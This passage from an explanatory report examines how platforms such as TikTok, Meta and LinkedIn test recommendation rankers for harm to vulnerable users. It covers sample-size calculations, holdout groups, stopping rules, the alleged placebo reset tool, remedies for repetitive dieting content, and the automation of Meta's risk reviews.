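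Results may also become outdated quickly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues found that earlier audits were difficult to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. This is unsurprising because TikTok's ranking and available videos keep changing. If a second audit gets a different result, TikTok may have fixed the problem, a trend may have passed, or the first result may have been a fluke.

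The UCLA researchers cite the same study as evidence that viewing time now influences TikTok's feed more than anything else, which is why they never used "like" on their accounts. That finding could become outdated too. If TikTok started giving more weight to likes or saves, a script that used only viewing time would underestimate how strongly the feed responds.

### A design for a launch test

A company testing a new ranker for dieting content could avoid many of these problems by basing its test accounts on the viewing records of real users, including some with eating disorders who had given explicit consent. The accounts would copy how long these users watch dieting videos compared with other videos, how often they search or save, and how their behaviour changes when a theme keeps appearing. Each account would imitate a different person, because a script based on average behaviour would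 leave out the users most likely to get an extreme feed.

The accounts would run in matched sets of four, with the same stated age, location, starting history and schedule. Two would linger on dieting videos. The other two would linger just as often and for just as long, but on randomly chosen videos. In each pair, one account would use the current ranker and the other would use the new one.

Suppose the average exposure shares for dieting videos came out like this. The numbers are invented.

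| Accounts | Current ranker | New ranker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linger on dieting videos | 20% | 32% | +12 points |
| Linger on random videos | 4% | 5% | +1 point |
| Gap | 16 points | 27 points | +11 points |

The new ranker shows slightly more dieting content to everyone, but most of the increase comes from a stronger response to accounts that linger on it. If dieting content had risen by 12 points both for accounts that linger on it and for those that don't, the cause would more likely be a general change, such as a new source of candidate posts.

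Detecting a smaller change would require many accounts. If accounts with the same script typically differ by 10 points and matching doesn't reduce that difference, the company would need about 126 sets, or 504 accounts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the gap. At 40 videos a day for a week, the accounts would record about 141,000 views. A classifier would have to label most of these, and people would check a sample from each of the four groups.

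Before the first test account starts scrolling, the team should write down the label definitions, the main measure and the limit that would stop the launch. Each video needs two labels, one for its theme and one for whether it breaks the rules. The people who check the labels shouldn't know which ranker chose a video, because someone who expects the new version to be worse may judge its videos more harshly.

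Before comparing the two rankers, the team should run two groups of accounts with the same scripts on the current ranker. Any difference between the groups shows how much variation to expect by chance, and a large difference may reveal a fault, such as one group's phones loading videos more slowly. The team should then repeat the main test in different weeks, with new accounts and fresh uploads. Outdated findings are less of a problem here than in an outside audit, because both rankers run at the same time and the launch decision follows soon after. But the next ranking change needs its own test. A large change in how people use the app also requires a new test, because the scripts would no longer match real behaviour.

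## How can a limited release reveal harm to a small group, and who goes unprotected?

Test accounts can't show whether an evening of dieting videos makes someone feel worse, so a team eventually has to give a new ranker to some real users to learn whether it hurts people. With a limited release, a harmful change reaches few people before the team notices. But when the change is a protection, the people at risk are those who don't get it.

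### Effects within a segment

Suppose that each week, 10% of users who watch a lot of dieting videos say the app made them feel worse about themselves with the current ranker, and 11% say so with the new one. Among all other users, the figure is 4% with either ranker. The new ranker raises the rate in the dieting segment by one percentage point, but if that segment makes up 2% of users, the overall average rises by only 0.02 points.

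To measure the new ranker's effect on a segment, evaluators can compare members who got the new ranker with members who got the old one. Comparing the segment with everyone else under the new ranker would show a seven-point gap, but six of those points existed before the test.

### How many people does it take?

This standard formula gives the number of survey answers needed for each ranker:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

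Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who feel worse with the old and new rankers. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). For a rise from 10% to 11%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1879 ÷ 0.0001, or about 14,750 answers.

That would be manageable if everyone in the test belonged to the segment and answered the survey.

| Who is in the test | People needed for each ranker |
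|---|---|
| Only segment members, all of whom answer | 14,750 |
| Random users, 2% of whom are in the segment, and all of whom answer | 740,000 |
| Random users, 2% of whom are in the segment, and 5% of whom answer | 15 million |

The last test would need 30 million people across the two rankers, a fifth of the roughly 150 million Americans who used TikTok in 2022. Larger harms are easier to find. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 answers for each ranker, roughly a quarter as many as detecting a rise from 10% to 11%.

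Oversampling means putting more of a small group into a test than its share of the population. If the team picks people from a list of segment members, it needs 295,000 of them for each ranker at a 5% response rate, instead of 15 million random users. The random test would also include about 295,000 segment members for each ranker, so for the same precision, oversampling exposes no more vulnerable people and spares more than 14 million others. To estimate the effect on the whole platform, the team then has to give each segment member less weight, or heavy viewers of dieting content will count too much in the average.

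Raising the response rate from 5% to 20% would help just as directly, reducing the number of segment members needed for each ranker to about 74,000. The team could ask one short question inside the app, at the same point in the test for both groups. Asking it before the test as well would make the comparison more precise. If people's two answers had a correlation of 0.5, the team would need a quarter fewer people. But it would lose far more than that if only about 15% of people answered the second time, as in Meta's 2020 survey.

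Exposure is much easier to measure, because the platform already records it for everyone. Suppose dieting videos make up 10% of the segment's feed on average, and individual users typically differ from that average by 10 points. Detecting a rise to 12% requires only about 390 segment members per ranker. A team could therefore check exposure in every test and save large surveys for changes that raise it. This would miss a change that makes people feel worse without showing them more of the theme.

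### The price of checking many segments

Checking more segments produces more false alarms, and correcting for them takes more people. The table applies the Bonferroni correction to the same rise from 10% to 11%.

| Segments checked | Threshold for each | Answers needed per segment for each ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14,750 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 21,000 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 28,100 |

Measures multiply the comparisons too. Four segments and five survey questions make twenty comparisons, so a team should choose one main question in advance.

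A team that will repeat any alarming comparison with new users can flag comparisons on weaker evidence at first, which makes it less likely to miss real harm.

When a test shows no significant rise, the team should also ask how large a harm the result can rule out. With 1,000 answers for each ranker, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.6 points. If 10% of people in both groups say they feel worse, the new ranker could still have raised the true figure to more than 12%.

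### LinkedIn's measure of inequality

Oversampling only works if the team knows which segment to worry about. LinkedIn, the professional networking site, has used a measure that can reveal uneven effects without naming a group in advance. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, explain how they applied the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare income inequality between countries, to a year of the company's experiments:

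**A = 1 − [(1/n) × Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) ÷ [(1/n) × Σ xᵢ]**

In this formula, xᵢ is one user's figure, such as their number of visits, and n is the number of users. ε sets how much weight the company gives to inequality, and this version works for any ε except 1. The index is 0 if all users have the same figure, and rises as the figures become more unequal.

The researchers imagine a site whose ten users each visit once a day. One change might double everyone's visits. Another might raise four users to 4.4 visits and cut the other six to 0.4, which would also double the average. With ε set to 0.5, the index would stay at 0 after the first change but rise to 0.26 after the second.

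To choose ε, LinkedIn asks a decision-maker to imagine a company with a million weekly sessions, 95% of which come from half its users. The decision-maker then says how many sessions they would give up to reduce that half's share to 70%. Someone who would accept a fall to about 750,000 sessions has an ε of roughly 0.5. For that person, a rise of 0.01 in the index is as bad as losing 1% of sessions.

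The index would have detected the change in the earlier example, where dieting videos doubled for 2% of users while the average fell slightly. With ε at 0.5, the index more than triples, from 0.028 to 0.090, even though the team doesn't know who the 2% are.

The index could also mislead a team that used it alone. If every user saw twice as many dieting videos, the index wouldn't change. If everyone started with two dieting videos and half the users then got none, it would jump from 0 to 0.5, although nobody saw more than before. LinkedIn designed its measure to detect when some people get too little of something good, such as visits or job applications. With harmful themes, the worry is that some people get too much, so a team should read the index together with the average exposure and the exposure of the top 1% of users.

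Every month, a core team at LinkedIn picked the experiments that had changed inequality most, in either direction, and met the people who ran them. If inequality had risen, the reviewers usually recommended finding out which users had lost out, for example by comparing countries or people with strong and weak professional networks. Saint-Jacques and colleagues report that changes with no average effect often affected some users. LinkedIn eventually cancelled one feature promotion that had looked neutral on average but increased inequality in engagement. The people who ran the experiments often hadn't intended such effects.

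An experiment on only part of the user base can show inequality falling even if the change raises it across the site. This can happen when the change helps moderately active users catch up with the most active ones, but the test leaves out people who rarely visit. LinkedIn therefore also estimates what would happen to the whole site if everyone in the target group got the change.

### Stopping early

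A team should stop a test early if the new ranker is plainly hurting people. But if it checks every day and stops at the first bad figure, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Stopping rules limit this risk by requiring stronger evidence at early checks. One common rule, O'Brien–Fleming, divides the difference between the two groups by the amount it would typically vary by chance. With a single early check halfway through, the result must exceed 2.37 to stop the test at that point, compared with a threshold of about 1.64 in a test with no early check.

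Teams usually apply such stopping rules to everyone's results together. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated a trial with 2,000 participants in which the treatment harmed only a tenth of them. Even when the harm was one standard deviation, a check halfway through stopped the trial less than 20% of the time.

At the halfway point, averaging over all 1,000 participants so far dilutes the evidence of harm to the affected group. The average effect is 0.1 standard deviations, which gives a test statistic of about 1.6. The same calculation for the hundred people in the affected group gives 5, far above the threshold.

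The researchers' solution, CLASH, works without anyone naming the affected group. It first uses machine learning to estimate how likely the treatment is to harm each participant, based on recorded traits such as age or device. It then gives likely victims more weight in an ordinary stopping rule. It leaves out each person's own result when estimating the harm to them, because otherwise anyone who had a bad week by chance would look like a victim and get a high weight.

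Adam and colleagues tried this on data from a technology company's 2022 test of a software update, which had 500,000 participants. The update made the experience much worse in one of eight regions and better in two. With checks after every 20,000 participants, the ordinary rule would have stopped the test at 60,000 and CLASH would have stopped it at 40,000. Since about half the participants got the update, CLASH would have spared about 10,000 people from it. A rule given the worst-affected region in advance would also have stopped the test at 40,000.

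This is good evidence for groups of moderate size that share an obvious trait. In the main simulations, the harmed group was at least an eighth of participants, much more than 2%. CLASH also depends on traits that predict who will suffer, so it cannot tell Ruth from Leila if the company records nothing that distinguishes them. It may also work less well if a team gives it hundreds of traits to search.

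Any stopping rule can miss slow harm, because a check in the first week can't detect an effect that takes a month to appear. A rule based on exposure to harmful content would trigger sooner than one based on how people feel.

When a rule gives a warning, people can end the whole test, end it only for the harmed group, or continue if the benefits are large and the harm is mild. If they end it for one group, the remaining users no longer represent everyone on the platform, but statisticians can correct the overall estimate by reweighting the results.

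### TikTok's holdout

In its best-known test, TikTok withheld a protection from some users. In December 2021 the company announced that it was trying out ways to "interrupt repetitive patterns" of videos on themes such as extreme dieting and loneliness. It did not disclose that some users would not get the change, an omission Blackburn and Blumenthal complained about in their letter. By early 2022, 90% of American users had the protection, and the other 10%, about 15 million people, were in a holdout group without it. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed this in August 2026, in an article reproduced by the blog post *The Headline Shook Me*.

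Chase Nasca, the 16-year-old whose feed TikTok later reviewed, was in the holdout. TikTok's system randomly selected his account for it on 25 January 2022, and he died the following month.

It is unclear whether being put in the holdout took a protection away from him or only delayed it. According to Businessweek, users in the holdout kept the old version of the app, while Carville writes that TikTok switched the safeguard off for them. Removing a protection seems worse than delaying it, but in both cases he went without it while most other users had it.

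TikTok's safety and algorithm teams carried out that review in March 2023, after Businessweek asked about his case. The 73% of videos that had sad themes but broke no rules included accounts by suicide survivors and videos about mental-health struggles and break-ups. Many of his searches were for sport and comedy, but he had also looked for songs about loneliness and hopelessness. The reviewers thought these songs had probably led the system to recommend more material like them. They wrote that the safeguards "did not take effect on this user by design".

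The review shows that Chase's feed was full of the kind of repetition that the safeguard was meant to interrupt. It doesn't prove that the feed caused his death, or that the safeguard would have prevented it. Nobody can know what he would have watched or how he would have felt with the safeguard on. A friend remembered that the videos Chase shared became much darker around the time of the selection. That is consistent with an effect of the test, but the friend was speaking a year later, and a worsening mood could have changed what Chase chose to watch and share. The main remedy for the almost 10% of videos that broke the rules was for TikTok to remove them for everyone, rather than to apply the safeguard.

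TikTok told Businessweek that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes were working as intended, and that it has since refined how it runs such tests. In a court filing reported in Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), the company confirmed that some users in its tests keep "the original experience" but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. If the safeguard worked, however, people in the holdout were less safe than everyone else, even if keeping the old version left them no worse off than before.

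### Did the holdout need to be so large?

The review recommended cutting the holdout to less than 1% of users and keeping each person in it for seven days instead of six months or a year. An update to the document warned that the smaller holdout had still left at least 1.8 million Americans unprotected.

The right holdout size depends on what TikTok wanted to measure. To find out whether the safeguard made feeds less repetitive, a few hundred heavily exposed users in each group might have been enough, as in the example with 390. Measuring daily use requires a larger holdout, because companies care about tiny changes in it. If half of all users open the app on a given day, the smallest change a company can reliably detect is about 0.04 percentage points with a holdout of 15 million, and about 0.11 points with 1.5 million.

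The larger holdout therefore made the measurement of daily use about three times as precise, but left ten times as many people without the safeguard. This fits the document's description of a balance between safety and the ability to measure daily use. The calculation doesn't prove TikTok's motives, since detecting very rare harms also requires large groups. In a lawsuit against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, the Hawaii Attorney General (2025) alleges that the company strictly limits any change that could reduce time spent on the app, including safety changes.

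A holdout as short as seven days could miss most of the effect of a safeguard against repetition, which may take weeks to change what people watch. Rotating people through the holdout also spreads the risk across more users. If TikTok picked a new 1% at random each week, about 41% of users would go without the safeguard for at least one week in a year, although few would do so for long.

### Alleged placebo tools

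New York's attorney general has accused TikTok of a different kind of experiment, involving "Algo Refresh", a tool that resets recommendations for people who want to escape unwanted content. The state's lawsuit alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children and teenagers, a version that did nothing, while they believed that it had reset their feeds (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*).

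The state alleges that TikTok repeated these tests in 2023 to study how the tool affected time on the app and advertising revenue. A product manager for digital wellbeing allegedly objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". The state also claims that even the working version had only a temporary effect.

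TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. It says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to understand how they work in the real world.

If the allegations are true, these tests are harder to defend than the holdout, because these users had noticed a problem and tried to fix it, whereas people in the holdout had not asked for anything. Someone who thinks the reset has worked may not try anything else, such as taking a break from the app. They may also blame themselves when the same videos come back.

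Pressing a button may make people feel more in control even if it does nothing, and a placebo group separates that feeling from the effect of the new recommendations. But patients in a drug trial normally know they may get a placebo. TikTok could have measured the effect on time spent without deceiving anyone, by showing a reminder about the tool to a random half of users and giving a working reset to everyone who pressed the button.

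### The case for withholding a protection

A holdout can expose a safety feature that doesn't work. TikTok tested a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day and found that it reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. According to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024), one project manager described the tool's real goal as improving public trust through media coverage. Without a comparison group, TikTok might have believed the tool worked, and outsiders would have had less reason to doubt it.

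Protections can also backfire. The celebrity clips that told people to go to bed increased late-night use, which only a comparison group revealed. Medical researchers justify withholding a treatment when experts are unsure whether it helps (equipoise). A company that is similarly unsure about a safeguard may protect more people in the long run by testing it than by assuming that it works.

That argument is strong at the start of a test and weakens as results come in. TikTok had already given its safeguard to 90% of users, which suggests it expected the change to be safe and useful. Within weeks, it could have compared how repetitive the two groups' feeds were. If the safeguard was working, uncertainty about daily use was a poor reason to withhold it from 15 million people for up to a year.

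The benefits to the public also depend on whether companies disclose the results. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compares court documents with the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok publish in Europe. It found that the companies track in detail how features affect minors but leave most of this information out of the published assessments. Users may therefore bear the risk of an experiment while neither they nor anyone else outside the company learns from it.

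### Consent and minors

Blackburn and Blumenthal accept that testing whether a feature works is common practice, but they object to testing how a protection affects engagement and to including minors. In their letter, they ask whether TikTok considered leaving minors out, whether it assessed the risks beforehand, and whether it still withholds protections from minors to measure engagement. They also ask how much the safeguard reduced exposure to harmful repetition, the result that would matter most for judging the test.

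People can't consent to an experiment they don't know about. Agreeing to an app's terms of service is weak consent to losing a specific protection, especially for a 16-year-old. But a platform can't ask permission for each of the tens of thousands of tests it runs a year, and most of them involve trivial changes. It could reasonably draw the line at changes that it describes as protecting people from serious harm. For those changes, users should at least know that some of them may not get the protection, and be able to switch it on.

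Asking for consent would make the results less representative, because people who are ashamed of their feeds may refuse. Randomly dividing the volunteers would still give a fair comparison among them. For minors, a company could rely on test accounts and evidence from consenting adults before giving the safeguard to everyone under 18. It would then learn less about teenagers, who may respond differently from adults.

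A former TikTok safety worker told Businessweek that such tests are common in the industry, but that this holdout was much too large and should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos. Excluding that content would have kept the safeguard on for the most dangerous themes and limited the test to milder ones.

### Ways to leave fewer people unprotected

The Pixel Envy blog post *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* calls the 90–10 split odd and contrasts it with Google's habit of trying a feature on a small group before releasing it more widely. Starting small makes sense for a new ranker that might be harmful, but it would leave even more people waiting for a safeguard that has already passed basic checks.

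In a staggered release, everyone gets the change eventually, in a random order. A platform might add a quarter of its users each week and compare those who have the change with those still waiting. For a platform with 150 million users, the table shows how many user-weeks would pass without a safeguard under different designs. One user-week is one person without the safeguard for one week.

| Design | Longest wait | Total time without the safeguard |
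|---|---|---|
| 10% of users wait for a year | 52 weeks | 780 million user-weeks |
| 10% of users wait for four weeks | 4 weeks | 60 million user-weeks |
| A new random 1% goes without each week for a year | Usually 1 week at a time | 78 million user-weeks |
| A quarter of users get the safeguard each week | 3 weeks | 225 million user-weeks |

The staggered release limits each person's wait to three weeks, but most users wait for some of that time. Its advantage is therefore clearest when engineers need to release the change gradually anyway, for example to check that it doesn't crash the app. It can't measure effects that take longer than three weeks to appear, because by then everyone has the change and there is no comparison group.

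A company that needs a longer test could add a stopping rule for individuals, such as switching on the safeguard for anyone in the holdout as soon as a listed theme exceeds 20% of their last two hundred videos. A feed in which 73% of the videos had sad themes would have triggered this rule, provided the company's software recognised those themes.

With this rule, the company could still test whether the safeguard prevents extreme feeds, without leaving anyone in one for months. It could count how many people in each group reach the limit, and keep counting holdout members as part of that group after switching on their safeguard. If 2% of the holdout reached the limit, compared with 1% of other users, about 2,300 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

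## What do teams do when a test finds a problem?

Suppose a test shows that a new ranker doubles the number of dieting videos shown to people who already see a lot of them. The team can cancel the change. But if the new ranker improves most people's feeds, or the current one has the same fault, the team may prefer to repair the ranking. It can limit how often a theme appears, stop recommending the theme, change which signals raise a video's score, ask people what they want to see, or give them controls over their feeds.

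### Limiting repetition

A dispersion rule usually applies at the re-ranking stage. The ranker still predicts that Ruth will spend a long time watching dieting videos, but the rule holds some of them back because she has just seen others like them.

According to KGI, TikTok limits repetition by spreading out videos on themes that include borderline extreme dieting and fitness, nudity and sexual activity, and "mental health narratives". TikTok's 2025 risk report doesn't disclose how much repetition the company allows, so outsiders can't tell whether a user would get five such videos in an evening or fifty.

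How much the rule reduces exposure depends on its exact form. If 40 of 200 videos are about dieting, a rule against showing two in a row could let all 40 through, spread across the evening. A rule that allows no more than two in any twenty would cut them to about 20. Either rule works only on videos that the classifier recognises as being about dieting. If the ranker would have shown 60 dieting videos and the classifier misses a fifth of them, 12 get through uncounted, on top of the 20 that the stricter rule allows.

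TikTok has published little evidence that its version of dispersion works. It rates the risk from extended use, repetition and social comparison as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Isola points out that TikTok supports the lower rating with counts of removed videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those counts can't show whether dispersion helps, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok doesn't remove. TikTok should have been able to measure the effect with its large holdout, but two US senators were still asking for the result in 2026. The European Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok's safeguards are inadequate.

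YouTube has a similar limit for teenagers. It covers videos that compare physical features and idealise some over others, videos that idealise particular weights or fitness levels, and videos of intimidation or fights without contact. YouTube introduced the limit in the United States and later extended it worldwide. It reached Europe in September 2024 (Galvin, 2024, *YouTube will begin limiting access to fitness videos for European teens*). YouTube doesn't appear to have published its threshold or any measured effect on teenagers.

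The best available evidence comes from related experiments. Sigerson and colleagues report that when YouTube diversified its home page recommendations, more people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months. In the Facebook experiment that demoted borderline nudity for its heaviest viewers, exposure fell and interactions rose slightly. These results suggest that limiting repetition doesn't necessarily drive people away, but neither experiment measured whether anyone felt better.

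### Keeping a theme out of recommendations

A team can also make a whole theme ineligible for recommendation, either for everyone or for users below a certain age.

Instagram relies heavily on age to decide which users to protect. Meta's *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (January 2024) announced limits on the sensitive content teenagers see. Instagram's Teen Accounts now restrict content, contact from other users and, in some cases, time on the app. These limits don't protect a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult, so Meta is expanding its age-estimation software worldwide, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Meta uses AI to place millions of teens in age-appropriate Instagram accounts* (2026).

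Meta reports halving age-restricted content for teenagers, but that figure counts only what Meta has chosen to restrict. Arturo Béjar raised the same problem in August 2026, when Meta agreed to an $18 billion child-safety settlement that brings new limits for minors' accounts. He called the settlement a "significant milestone" but objected that "it allows Meta to define harm", according to Fortune's *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (2026).

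Making content ineligible for recommendation suits material that is risky in any amount, such as advice on taking steroids. It works poorly for videos like the salmon dinner, which are harmful mainly when a user sees many of them.

### Lowering the weight of watch time

In the earlier example with X's weights, a dieting video ranked above a photo from a band the user follows because of the video's predicted viewing time. Halving the weight on viewing time, from 0.004 to 0.002 per second, would cut the video's final score from 0.48 to 0.34. The photo would score 0.38 and rank first.

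But watch time also carries useful information. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected the knowledge of 18 specialists, most from large platforms, in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They describe how YouTube began to reward watch time as well as clicks in 2012. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept using the site. A platform that cut the weight of watch time for every video might end up recommending more clickbait.

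Abandoning predictions altogether has larger drawbacks. In experiments in 2020, a mostly chronological feed reduced the time users spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. It also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The chronological feed lacked the quality signals included in the usual ranking.

A narrower change is to alter the weights for one theme. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, but kept using them for other posts. A team could do the same with watch time for dieting videos. The time Ruth spends watching them would then no longer push them up her feed, and recommendations based on her other interests would work as before. Facebook's example shows that such a change is practical, but it doesn't show how the change would affect someone like Ruth.

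### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform can also ask a random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict the answer for everyone else, and add that prediction to the score:

**new score = old score + w × P(user would say the post was worth their time)**

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys like this. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted survey answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

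But the predictions are weak. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explained about 4% of the variation. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some users and subjects than for others. If few people with eating disorders answer the survey, the model may learn what the average viewer thinks of dieting videos and apply that to Ruth.

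Newer experiments have had encouraging results for average users. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a seven-day test on 5.1% of a short-video platform's traffic, in which both satisfaction and watch time rose. *SaFRO* (2026) describes a 60-day test of a satisfaction-based ranking for search results on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Users who got this ranking were more likely to keep coming back than those who got an engagement-based one, and the gap widened during the test. So a company can ask people what they want without losing its audience. Neither experiment tested for harm to a vulnerable group.

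Ranking by what people say they want can produce a very different feed from ranking by engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers reordered people's feeds by the values those people said they wanted to see, and the new order had no correlation with the engagement-based one. *Bonsai* lets people describe the feed they want in their own words. Ruth could then ask for no dieting videos on a good day, and the system could keep filtering them out when she is having a bad day.

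Better rankings may still do little for general wellbeing. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to reorder, replace or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the usual ranking or one of five alternatives, most of which aimed to reduce hostility between political camps. Polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations. Wellbeing didn't change, and people reported slightly more negative experiences on social media.

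That fits the workshop's conclusion that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To detect a change of 0.05, a team would need about 6,300 answers in each group. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". It had reduced unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but found it much harder to make them happier in general. A team repairing a feed should therefore check exposure to the theme and specific bad experiences within the affected segment.

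### Leaving it to the user

The "not interested" button and resets, which clear some or all of the user history that the ranker uses, let users make their own choices, and the company doesn't have to guess who is vulnerable. But few people use such tools unless they are on by default, according to figures from KGI and from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Tool | Share of users when they must act | Share when it is on by default |
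|---|---|---|
| Hidden like counts (Meta) | 0.72% | 35% |
| Daily screen-time reminder (TikTok) | | 77–91% |
| Screen-time breaks (TikTok) | About 1.5% | |
| Reminders to take a break (Instagram, teenagers) | 0.4% | |
| "Not interested" (Instagram, over about six months) | 0.029% | |

About three users in every ten thousand (0.029%) pressed "not interested". Making a button easier to find can help, and one platform raised the use of its controls as much as tenfold, but the same increase here would bring the rate to only 0.29%.

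Rare signals can still improve the ranking for everyone if a model learns from them. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the small cross that hides a post to predict which posts other people would dislike. When the ranking included these predictions, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% less common.

Resets have a different weakness. They give users a break but don't change how the ranking responds to them. Suppose Ruth's feed is 30% dieting videos and a reset returns it to 3%. If she still watches those videos 30% longer than others, her feed is back to 30% after ten rounds in the simple feedback model.

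A platform could limit repetition of listed themes by default and let people switch the limit off. A dietitian who wants more dieting videos would have to switch it off, while the limit would apply to Ruth without her having to do anything.

### What the remedies hide by mistake

All these remedies can suppress material that people value. Recovery videos are especially at risk of being suppressed because they share many features with the videos a team wants to limit. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of dieting videos and 40% of recovery videos, and the platform stops recommending the flagged videos. The numbers in the table are invented.

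| | Dieting videos before → after | Recovery videos before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20 → 4 | 5 → 3 |
| Leila | 2 → 0.4 | 20 → 12 |

The classifier protects Ruth by removing sixteen dieting videos, though she also loses two recovery videos. Leila had few dieting videos to lose, but the same classifier removes eight of her recovery videos and, with them, much of her community.

A limit on repetition would usually do less harm than a ban, because users could still see a few videos on each theme. Such a limit might have helped Amy Russell, whose feed led her to an ADHD diagnosis and then kept showing her mental-health videos. She could still have seen the first useful video, but fewer of the later ones.

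There is little public evidence about how often ranking changes hide recovery, health or minority content. The closest evidence is about removal. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta staff told the Guardian in November 2026 that AI moderation often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and takes down posts it shouldn't. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and find 10% more violations. Both could be true, because a lower average error rate can hide a higher one in a minority language. Ranking errors are harder to notice than wrongful removals, since a creator can see that a post has gone but may not know why fewer people are watching.

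Users can cause this kind of suppression deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues report that people often use blocks and reports to push down posts they don't want others to see. A hostile group could do this to posts by disabled people, like those that helped Sylvia Colt-Lacayo. Some platforms therefore cap the influence of these signals or give less weight to users who seem to be abusing them.

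Before launching a fix, a team should count recovery videos as well as dieting videos, and check the classifier's errors separately for each language and community. It should also ask people in recovery whether the new feed still shows them what they came for.

### Who decides?

Even a remedy that works in a test may never launch. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four places where a company can use a measure: its overall goals, a team's goals for the next six to twelve months, its launch criteria, and the weights in the ranking. If survey answers appear only in the weights while the team's goals are based on the number of daily users, the team has reason to reduce the weight on survey answers whenever they conflict with those goals.

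Launch criteria often include guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit. Teams can use these to block growth features that harm users, but also safety features that reduce growth. According to KGI's February 2026 report, TikTok's leaders would accept a fall of no more than 5% in viewing time from tools meant to help people limit their use, even for minors and excessive users. The heaviest-using tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app. A tool that cut this by 5%, the most allowed, would reduce their use by about 12 minutes a day and leave nearly four hours.

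The evidence for this limit comes from internal documents quoted in filings against TikTok, including a complaint by Kentucky and an expert report for the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs chose the quotations, and the companies they are suing say they haven't yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. The limit applied to screen-time tools, so it doesn't show how TikTok judges changes to its ranking. Still, the documents are specific, and one employee's comment links the concern to lost advertising revenue.

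The same filings describe limits on how much a ranking change at Meta could worsen safety, apparently 0.24% for teenagers and 0.1% for users in general. This looks like a decision to protect teenagers less, but there may be a statistical reason. Results for a small group vary more by chance. If teenagers made up about a sixth of a test, their figure would be about 2.4 times as noisy as the overall one. A wider limit would then avoid false alarms, but it would also let more harm through. If a hundred launches each worsened safety by the full amount allowed, the total decline would be about 27% for teenagers and 11% for everyone.

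A guardrail report may reveal little about harm to vulnerable users. *NEXT* (2026) describes a new source of video recommendations that raised watch time by 0.53% on a platform with about 100 million users. The researchers found no statistically significant worsening in their safety guardrails, but they don't report a separate result for vulnerable users. Even if they did, a safety measure that counts rule violations would miss extra dieting videos that break no rules.

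### Meta's risk reviews

Many companies also review the risks of a change separately from its test results. At Meta, human reviewers once had to approve updates before they reached billions of people. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews, according to internal documents. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements. The team itself would confirm that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including risks to young people.

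Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated work and was necessary for speed, provided people checked the results.

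Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, still used human expertise for new and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said in an interview reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that people write the rules in advance and the software applies them. In March 2026, Protti wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI was now at the core of the programme and strengthened experts' decisions.

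These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If people write a rule and software applies it to a thousand projects, Meta can say that people made the decision even though, as critics say, nobody looked at the individual project. Whether this process catches repeated dieting videos depends largely on what the rules require. A small increase in the weight of watch time might look low-risk on a questionnaire. But if a rule required a replay for heavy viewers of dieting videos after every ranking change, software would apply it more reliably than busy reviewers could.

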